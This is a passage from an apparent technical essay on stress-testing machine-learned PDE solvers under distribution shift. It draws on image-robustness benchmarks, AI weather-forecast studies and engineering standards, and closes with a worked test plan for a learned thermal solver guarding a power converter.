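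Mintun and colleagues also found that a network needs only a few training images resembling a corruption to handle it well. The distance from a corruption to the nearest training alteration predicted the error much better than the distance between the averages of the two sets. Distances between whole distributions, such as the one SIMSHIFT uses, can therefore mislead a PDE tester, because a foundation model's training data may be far from a stressor on average and still include some cases almost identical to it.

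*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that large collections of web images already contain blur, noise and JPEG artefacts, so most of ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on them. The paper's replacement benchmark uses six artificial distortions, including mosaics made of other pictures, bent vertical strips and overlaid stickers. The scores of the 58 models tested were much more spread out on this benchmark than on ImageNet-C.

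Fine-tuning one model on the six distortions raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The distorted images therefore still contain enough information to identify the objects. The gains also show that the test would quickly lose its value if developers trained on it.

Learned solvers face the same risk. Training on random bumps made Roy, Chakraborty and Alam's DeepONet much better at handling bumps, but this doesn't show that it can handle a sensor that drifts slowly. Testing that kind of generalization requires keeping some stressors hidden. Wyder and colleagues' benchmark already hides its test data, but entrants know they will face noise and short records.

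Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions into validation and test sets, as researchers already do with images. For PDEs, benchmark organisers could publish the range of use, such as viscosities from 0.0005 to 0.002 and sensor errors up to 5%, along with a few stressors for development. They would keep the other stressors secret and run the submitted networks themselves. If the public stressors were random noise and lower viscosity, the hidden ones might include a drifting sensor and a heat source with sharp edges.

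Hidden stressors still have to be fair. Koh and colleagues note that no model can handle arbitrary shifts, so each stressor should lie within the published range of use, and a network trained on that stressor should be able to do well on it. Repeated submissions leak information about a hidden test, so the organisers would need to limit submissions and occasionally replace old stressors.

### Satellite images as a case in between

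Tests on satellite images partly resemble PDE tests because many of the disturbances have known physical causes. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies 12 corruptions at five severities to six tasks, including scene classification and object detection. Clouds, haze and changes in brightness come from the environment. Blur, two kinds of noise, missing strips and compression come from the sensor or data transmission. Rotation, scaling and displacement come from the position of the aircraft or satellite.

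The benchmark measures robustness as the drop from clean accuracy to average accuracy under corruption. For scene classification, the drop ranged from 3.9 to 29.4 points. VHM had the smallest drop, from 80.6% to 76.7%, while the larger version of GeoRSCLIP dropped by 5.6 points, from 97.4% to 91.8%. Ranking by the drop alone would put VHM ahead of GeoRSCLIP, even though GeoRSCLIP is 15 points more accurate on corrupted images. The average also hides GeoRSCLIP's weakness to motion blur, which cut its accuracy to 71.0%.

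Rotation is the most instructive case for PDEs. Rotating an image of an airport doesn't change its class label, but a map of the airport's buildings must rotate with the image. Because the correct answer changes by a known rule, nobody has to label the image again. Many PDEs have similar symmetries. If a tester rotates a square plate by 90 degrees, along with its heat source, conductivity and boundary conditions, the correct temperatures rotate with it. The tester therefore has an exact test without running the reference solver again.

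### What PDE testers have and what they lack

| | Image classifiers | Learned PDE solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer for a changed input | The old label, while the object is recognisable | A new run of the reference solver |
| Scale of severity | Usually levels 1 to 5 | Often physical units, such as viscosity or sensor error |
| Checks without a correct answer | Agreement between models | Conservation laws, boundary values, the residual |
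| Shared stressors | ImageNet-C and its successors | Mostly specific to each study |
| Public models to compare | Hundreds | Few, mainly foundation models |
| Naturally shifted data | Ten datasets in WILDS alone | Very few, such as RealPDEBench's five systems |

PDE testers can usually measure error under shift directly by comparing a model with a reference solver, which is their biggest advantage over vision researchers. The limits are computing time and the solver's own accuracy. A valid PDE problem has a correct solution however far its conditions are from training, whereas a snowstorm can hide the object in a photograph so that the label is no longer a fair answer. New photographs also need human labeling, and vision researchers have looked for ways to avoid it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), for example, predicts accuracy under shift from how often pairs of models agree.

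Physical units let an engineer compare a test with the conditions on site. A viscosity of 0.0005 means the same to everyone, while "fog, level 3" depends on the software that drew the fog. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) warns that equal nominal levels may affect models differently. Equal levels in physical units may too, but each level has a meaning that doesn't depend on a model.

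Image classification has no close equivalent to the conservation checks available for PDE solvers. If a predicted flow in a closed tank gains 3% in mass, the prediction is wrong, and we can tell without knowing the correct solution. Passing the check doesn't show that a prediction is correct, because a network can conserve mass and still put it in the wrong place.

Results are hard to combine because there are few shared stressors and public models. Taori and colleagues could fit their line because 78 ordinary ImageNet models were available to download. Anyone who wants to fit such a line for PDE solvers usually has to train the networks, as Shikhman did. Publishing the trained weights and the code that generates each stressor would let others add points to the same plot.

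The lack of naturally shifted data is harder to fix. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, was often of little or no use for predicting robustness to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped with natural shifts, and even that didn't always work. Nearly all PDE stressors are also artificial, since testers create them by changing the settings of a simulation. Only more measurements can show whether robustness to them carries over to real equipment.

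## The case for testing before deployment, and a worked test plan

The argument for stress-testing a learned solver before anyone relies on it has four premises:

1. A low error on ordinary test cases doesn't settle how the solver will behave when conditions change.
2. Conditions in use will differ from those in training.
3. Users often can't recognise a wrong prediction, because it looks plausible and they have no correct solution to compare it with.
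4. Before deployment, a reference solver can supply the correct solution.

If all four premises hold, the best time to find out where the solver fails is before deployment. But each premise faces a serious objection, and AI weather forecasting provides evidence on both sides.

### Equal test errors, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. One of its examples is a simple epidemic model, in which each infected person infects others at a rate β and recovers after D days on average. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine β − 1/D but not β and D separately.

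| Fit to the early data | β | D | Early growth per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 days | 10% | 15% |
| B | 0.6 | 2 days | 10% | 1.5% |

A test near the peak would separate A from B, but more early data of the same kind would not. D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks that differed only in their random seed. For example, their classifiers for eye disease had similar accuracy on images from familiar cameras, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a camera type absent from training.

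Ordinary accuracy often predicts which model will be best under shift, as it does for many image classifiers and for foundation models in longer forecasts. Engineers still need to test under shift, because a ranking doesn't show whether the error will stay within a tolerance. For example, Shikhman's FNOs had the lowest baseline errors on all five equations, but their errors grew about 18-fold on a finer Poisson grid.

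### Conditions that nobody listed

No list of stressors is complete. A solver that passed every planned test may still fail after a supplier changes a fan or dust collects between cooling fins.

This limits what a pass means, but it is a weak reason not to test. A failure in one condition is enough reason not to use the solver in that condition, even if the testers overlooked many others. A pass supports a claim only about the tested conditions, so testing naturally leads to a statement of the range of conditions in which the solver may be used.

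The list of stressors should come from people who know the application. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation*, tested models in climate science, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, quantum chromodynamics and wireless communications. Small structured perturbations destabilised predictions in all five fields, even for models that were accurate under normal conditions. The patterns of failure differed between fields, which is a good reason not to copy a list from another field. The study doesn't show how often such failures would occur in practice, because structured perturbations can be far more damaging than ordinary noise.

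Where the training range covers the intended use, the easiest alternative to testing is to keep the solver within that range. But the software can check only the inputs it receives, so it won't detect dust that no sensor measures. Checking each input separately misses unfamiliar combinations, such as slow air on a hot day when the training data included both conditions but never together. Strict limits can also exclude most of the intended use. If a solver has 20 independent inputs and each stays within its limits 95% of the time, all 20 do so at once only 36% of the time.

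### Can checks during use replace the tests?

A temperature field that is 8 °C too low everywhere can look just like the correct field for slightly faster air. Some methods try to catch such errors by estimating the uncertainty of each prediction. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* describes a method that trains a second network to predict the size of the first network's error at each point. The developer then compares predicted and actual errors on calibration cases. If, say, the actual error is below 1.4 times the predicted error in 95% of those cases, the developer multiplies all later error estimates by 1.4.

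This step, called conformal calibration, has a mathematical guarantee only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, which is not true under distribution shift. *Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (2026) makes this point and cites evidence that several uncertainty methods for neural operators fail even moderately far from the training conditions.

Other results are more encouraging. Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning*, fitted a statistical model to a trained network's errors, using the network's internal features. On five PDE benchmarks with varying shapes, the model's uncertainty estimates were about as well calibrated as those from an ensemble of networks, took far less computing, and held up when the shapes shifted. A check made during use still needs to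 be tested under each particular shift, by applying the shift, running the reference solver and counting the errors the check misses.

Another option is to estimate the network's error from the PDE itself. In *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design*, Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026) divide the network's residual by the equation's slope at the prediction, which for a PDE means solving a linear system. This is one step of Newton's method, and they prove that the estimate is off by at most a constant times the square of the original error.

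The equation u² = 4 shows when this works. Suppose the physically correct solution is u = 2. The residual is u² − 4, and its slope is 2u.

| Prediction | True error | Residual | Slope | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 4.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | −1.50 | −3.75 | 1.0 | −3.75 |
| −1.9 | −3.90 | −0.39 | −3.8 | 0.10 |

The estimate is very accurate when the prediction is already close to the true solution. At 0.5, the check correctly flags an error, but subtracting the estimated error would give 4.25, which is further from the truth. At −1.9, the check misses a very large error because the prediction is close to the equation's other solution. Nonlinear PDEs can also have several solutions, and a large shift might push a network towards the wrong one.

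Singh and colleagues calculate these estimates before deployment, on inputs drawn from the training distribution, and train a correction model on them. The method is fast because predictions after deployment need no further linear solves, but the proof covers only the average error over the training distribution. To guard against distribution shift, a user would have to calculate the residual for each new input or test the correction model on shifted cases.

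### Solver runs and trial operation

In Singh and colleagues' largest example, the design of insulating connectors for buildings, optimization took 178 hours with the conventional solver and 18 minutes with the network. A test plan that required hundreds of conventional solutions could use up much of the time saved.

However, the number of test runs doesn't grow with later use. A team that trained a network on a solver's output has also already run that solver many times. Adding 59 test runs to Setinek and colleagues' 512 heatsink simulations would have taken 12% more computing, and 59 are enough to bound the error on 95% of cases in one condition. Each extra condition requires more runs, so the most likely and most dangerous conditions have to come first in the plan.

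The reference solver may also be wrong under stress-test conditions, particularly in turbulent flow, where it relies on approximations. The plan therefore needs some comparison with physical measurements as well.

Instead of running these tests, a team could run the network beside the old system for a few months and compare the results. Such a trial includes real sensors, real users and conditions that the testers forgot to list. But it reveals errors only if the true answer eventually becomes known, and it may never meet the dangerous conditions, which a simulated test can include on purpose. If an extreme condition has an independent 1% chance of occurring each day, a 90-day trial has a 40% chance of missing it.

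### Weather forecasts of record heat

Record-breaking weather is a natural stress test for AI weather models because it lies outside the range of past local conditions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based model. It defined records for each location and calendar month, using data from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, there were 162,751 cases of record heat, counting neighbouring locations separately.

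Across all conditions, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most forecast lengths. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three AI models at almost every length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel.

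Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison wasn't like for like. A model trained with a squared-error loss predicts the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES produces one possible outcome. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The AI model forecasts the average, 39 °C, so it doesn't predict a record even if it has learned the odds perfectly.

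They therefore compared AI models that produce many possible outcomes with the European centre's conventional ensemble, on heat over land in 2022. In forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast did 24% and 21% better than the conventional ensemble on a standard score for the predicted probability of a record. Between 39% and 45% of observed records were hotter than every member of the conventional ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

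These results depend partly on which data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used the starting states of HRES, which contained 795,818 heat records. The reanalysis ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. When they scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the conventional ensemble predicted records better than both AI models three days ahead. When they used observations from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 10% and 7%.

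In their reply, Wessel and colleagues argue convincingly about which forecasts users should compare, but they don't rule out limits on how far AI models can extrapolate. The two studies also differ on whether ordinary accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on record-breaking events. For models that predict a single outcome, the ranking reversed on records. WeatherNext 2's advantage was about the same on records (24%) as overall (25%). Nobody could have known which pattern to expect without testing on the records.

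### Hurricanes and a successful trial

The evidence from hurricanes is more favourable to AI. The *Forecast Verification Report* for the 2025 season (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the model was better from 48 to 120 hours ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to 6 September 2026 the model beat the official five-day track forecasts by as much as 30%.

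It also did well on extreme storms. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in 2025, was one of three Atlantic storms that year to reach Category 5, the highest strength. Slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, list DeepMind's model as the best at forecasting Melissa's track. In October 2026, the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). A single storm is weak evidence, however, and Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane that year (NOAA, 2026, *Hurricane season wrap-up*).

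A model that forecasts storm tracks well may still forecast wind speeds poorly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located the storm more accurately than the conventional ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still tended to underestimate peak winds. The European centre's own AI model underestimated them more severely. Lowry reports that its 2025 track forecasts were about as good as DeepMind's, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. When the developers applied a correction introduced in August 2026 to the 2025 storms, the intensity error fell to about a third of its original size.

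The Hurricane Center and its partners verified these AI models before using them for operational decisions, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Forecasters then treated the output as one source of guidance alongside their existing tools. Weather services can learn a lot from such a trial because they soon observe where each storm went. Tests before deployment matter more for a sealed machine, whose operator may never observe its hottest point.

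### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which Setinek and colleagues say is making robustness to distribution shift a legal requirement, applies only to high-risk systems. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, but it sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no particular stress test.

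Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires to pass an outside safety assessment, such as some machines and medical devices. The Act also lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A learned solver that helps a design office compare heat sinks would normally not be high-risk, but one that limits the load on a power station's equipment might be.

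The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Engineering standards give more practical guidance. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes V&V 20, a standard for checking simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer against experiments. It compares the difference E between simulation and measurement with a combined uncertainty:

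u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The three terms are the uncertainties from the numerical method, the simulation's inputs and the measurement. Suppose a solver predicts a peak of 92 °C and an experiment gives 93 °C, so E = −1 °C. If the three uncertainties are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 °C, u is about 1 °C. Using the range E ± 2u, the solver's modelling error lies between −3 and +1 °C, so the true peak could be 3 °C hotter than the solver predicts.

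Another ASME standard, V&V 40, covers simulations of medical devices. It ties the amount of evidence to the risk, which depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. By the same reasoning, a learned solver that shortlists designs for later simulation needs much less testing than one used to set a limit that nobody will check.

NASA introduced its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. During that flight, engineers used a tool called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than the debris in the tests Crater was based on. Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result because they believed it overestimated damage. They had no sound basis for either trusting or dismissing a prediction so far outside the tested range. Under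 the standard, users rate a model's credibility on several factors, including validation, uncertainty and how well they know the results' sensitivity to changes.

None of these standards sets a pass mark for a learned solver. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), which advises the US Department of Energy, recommends that users set one before testing. For uses with serious consequences, it proposes trials in simulation, then on the real control hardware, then in "shadow mode", where the model runs live but its output controls nothing. Any change to the model, data or operating range should trigger new tests.

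### A worked plan: purpose and tolerance

Suppose a firm wants to use a learned solver to keep a power converter from overheating. A fan blows air through metal fins, and the solver uses the air speed, the inlet air temperature and the heat the converter gives off to predict the steady temperature at every point. The hottest point is deep inside, where there is no sensor. Damage begins at 125 °C, so the control software picks the highest load for which the predicted peak is at most 115 °C.

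| Input | Training range | Intended range |
|---|---|---|
| Air speed | 2–6 m/s | 1–6 m/s |
| Inlet air temperature | 15–35 °C | 15–45 °C |
| Heat | 0.5–2 kW | 0.5–2 kW |

The intended range is wider because filters clog and summers are hot.

The tolerance comes from the 10 °C margin between the software's limit and the temperature at which damage occurs. The air-speed sensor is accurate to 5%, and the temperature rise is roughly proportional to 1/√speed, so sensor error could make a calculated rise of 80 °C wrong by about 2 °C. The reference solver might be 3 °C too low, as in the V&V 20 example. That leaves 5 °C for the network's error. Adding the three allowances is cautious, since it assumes that all the errors are in the same direction.

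A relative error would be a poor choice here. In Setinek and colleagues' heatsink task, the temperature error along one line was only about 2% under distribution shift. If the temperatures were in kelvin, which their flow software uses, a 2% error at 350 K would be 7 °C, more than this firm's whole allowance.

Before using the solver as a reference, the engineers run ten cases on three grids, halving the spacing each time. The peak changes by 1.6 °C between the coarse and medium grids and by 0.4 °C between the medium and fine ones. Since each halving divides the change by four, the remaining error on the medium grid is about 0.4 × 4/3 ≈ 0.5 °C, the figure in the V&V 20 example. That is good enough, and a run on the medium grid takes 1.5 hours, compared with 12 on the fine one.

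### The tests and the decision rule

The firm trains five networks on the same 600 simulations, each with a different seed. It chooses among them using 40 new cases that it won't use again. Half of these cases are ordinary, and half have slow or hot air.

| Network | Average error, ordinary cases | Largest underestimate, slow or hot air |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 °C | 6.1 °C |
| 2 | 0.8 °C | 9.6 °C |
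| 3 | 0.9 °C | 4.4 °C |
| 4 | 1.0 °C | 5.8 °C |
| 5 | 0.9 °C | 7.0 °C |

On ordinary error alone, the firm would have picked network 2. It picks network 3.

The next check needs no solver. At the same load and air speed, making the inlet air 10 °C hotter should raise the peak temperature by slightly more than 10 °C, because warm air is a little less dense. Network 3 raises it by only 9.3 °C on average, so it may slightly underestimate the peak in hot weather.

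The main tests divide the conditions beyond the training range into bands. Four bands cover slower air, each 0.25 m/s wide, and two cover hotter air, each 5 °C wide. In every band, the engineers draw speeds and inlet temperatures at random from the site's records and let the control software choose the load. This matters because the software searches for the highest load that seems safe, so it may favour loads at which the network's prediction is too low.

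The firm writes down its decision rule before the first run:

- A case fails if the reference solver's peak is more than 5 °C above the network's, or if the solver won't converge even with smaller steps.
- Each band gets 93 cases and passes with at most one failure.
- Testing starts with ordinary conditions and moves outwards. After a band fails, the firm tests no further in that direction.
- If slow air and hot air both pass somewhere, a final set of 93 cases combines them.

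The number 93 makes it unlikely that a bad band passes. If 5% of all cases in a band would fail, the chance of at most one failure in 93 is

0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 0.05

Requiring no failures in 59 cases gives the same protection with fewer runs, but it rejects more good networks. A network that fails in only 1% of cases would pass this test 55% of the time, compared with 76% for the 93-case test.

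Moving outwards also limits the risk of approving a bad band, without a correction for the number of bands. A bad band can be approved only if the network first passes the nearest bad band in that direction, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. With separate tests for slow air, hot air and the combination, the total risk is at most 15%. Using 119 cases per band would reduce that limit to 5%.

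The firm also runs 20 cases in which dust blocks one gap between the fins, a stressor the network can't detect. If the whole plan goes ahead, it needs 804 runs on the medium grid. With the grid check, that comes to about 1,340 hours of computing, or under six days on ten machines. Testing therefore takes more computing than the training data, which took 900 hours, but the firm accepts this because a damaged converter would cost far more.

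### Results and the permitted range

| Conditions | Average error (95% interval) | Largest underestimate | Failures in 93 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 °C (0.8–1.0) | 2.6 °C | 0 | Pass |
| Air at 1.75–2 m/s | 1.2 °C (1.1–1.4) | 3.9 °C | 0 | Pass |
| Air at 1.5–1.75 m/s | 1.7 °C (1.5–1.9) | 5.4 °C | 1 | Pass |
| Air at 1.25–1.5 m/s | 2.9 °C (2.5–3.3) | 8.8 °C | 6 | Fail |
| Air at 1–1.25 m/s | – | – | – | Not tested |
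| Inlet at 35–40 °C | 1.0 °C (0.9–1.1) | 2.9 °C | 0 | Pass |
| Inlet at 40–45 °C | 1.3 °C (1.1–1.5) | 4.1 °C | 0 | Pass |
| Air at 1.5–2 m/s and inlet at 35–45 °C | 2.2 °C (1.9–2.5) | 7.0 °C | 3 | Fail |

The intervals come from resampling the test cases, since the firm will use only this one network. The decision does not depend on them. In the band from 1.25 to 1.5 m/s, even the upper end of the interval is well below 5 °C, yet six cases exceeded the tolerance.

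The rule requires evidence that the network is safe in this band, and the firm doesn't have it. Those six failures don't prove that the band is unacceptable, since a network with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would produce six or more failures in 93 cases about a third of the time. But the firm can't run another 93 cases and hope for a better result, because it fixed the rule in advance.

The network may set the load at air speeds down to 1.5 m/s if the inlet air is at or below 35 °C, and down to 2 m/s if it is above 35 °C but no hotter than 45 °C. Because the speed sensor can read 5% too high, the software requires readings of at least 1.6 and 2.1 m/s, respectively. Outside the permitted range, the software caps the heat load at 0.8 kW, which is safe even at 1 m/s and 45 °C according to the reference solver. Based on the site's records, this cap would apply in 6% of operating hours.

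In the dust test, the network underestimated the peak temperature in all 20 cases, by 6 to 11 °C. The reference solver made almost the same error when the engineers gave it the clean shape, so the error comes from missing information about the dust, and more training on clean fins wouldn't help. The firm adds a pressure sensor, which can detect a blocked gap, and the software switches to the 0.8 kW cap whenever the pressure drop across the fins is abnormal.

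Next, the network runs in shadow mode for 13 weeks, while the old fixed limits still control the converter. Each week, the engineers pick five logged cases at random from within the permitted range and run the reference solver on them. If none of the 65 cases fails, the firm has the same 95% assurance for the conditions that occurred, including any that its list of stressors missed. Those weeks may not include a heatwave, so the firm can't use the trial to widen the permitted range.

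If the firm later retrains the network to handle slower air, the permitted range no longer applies, and the firm has to test the new network across the bands again with new test cases.
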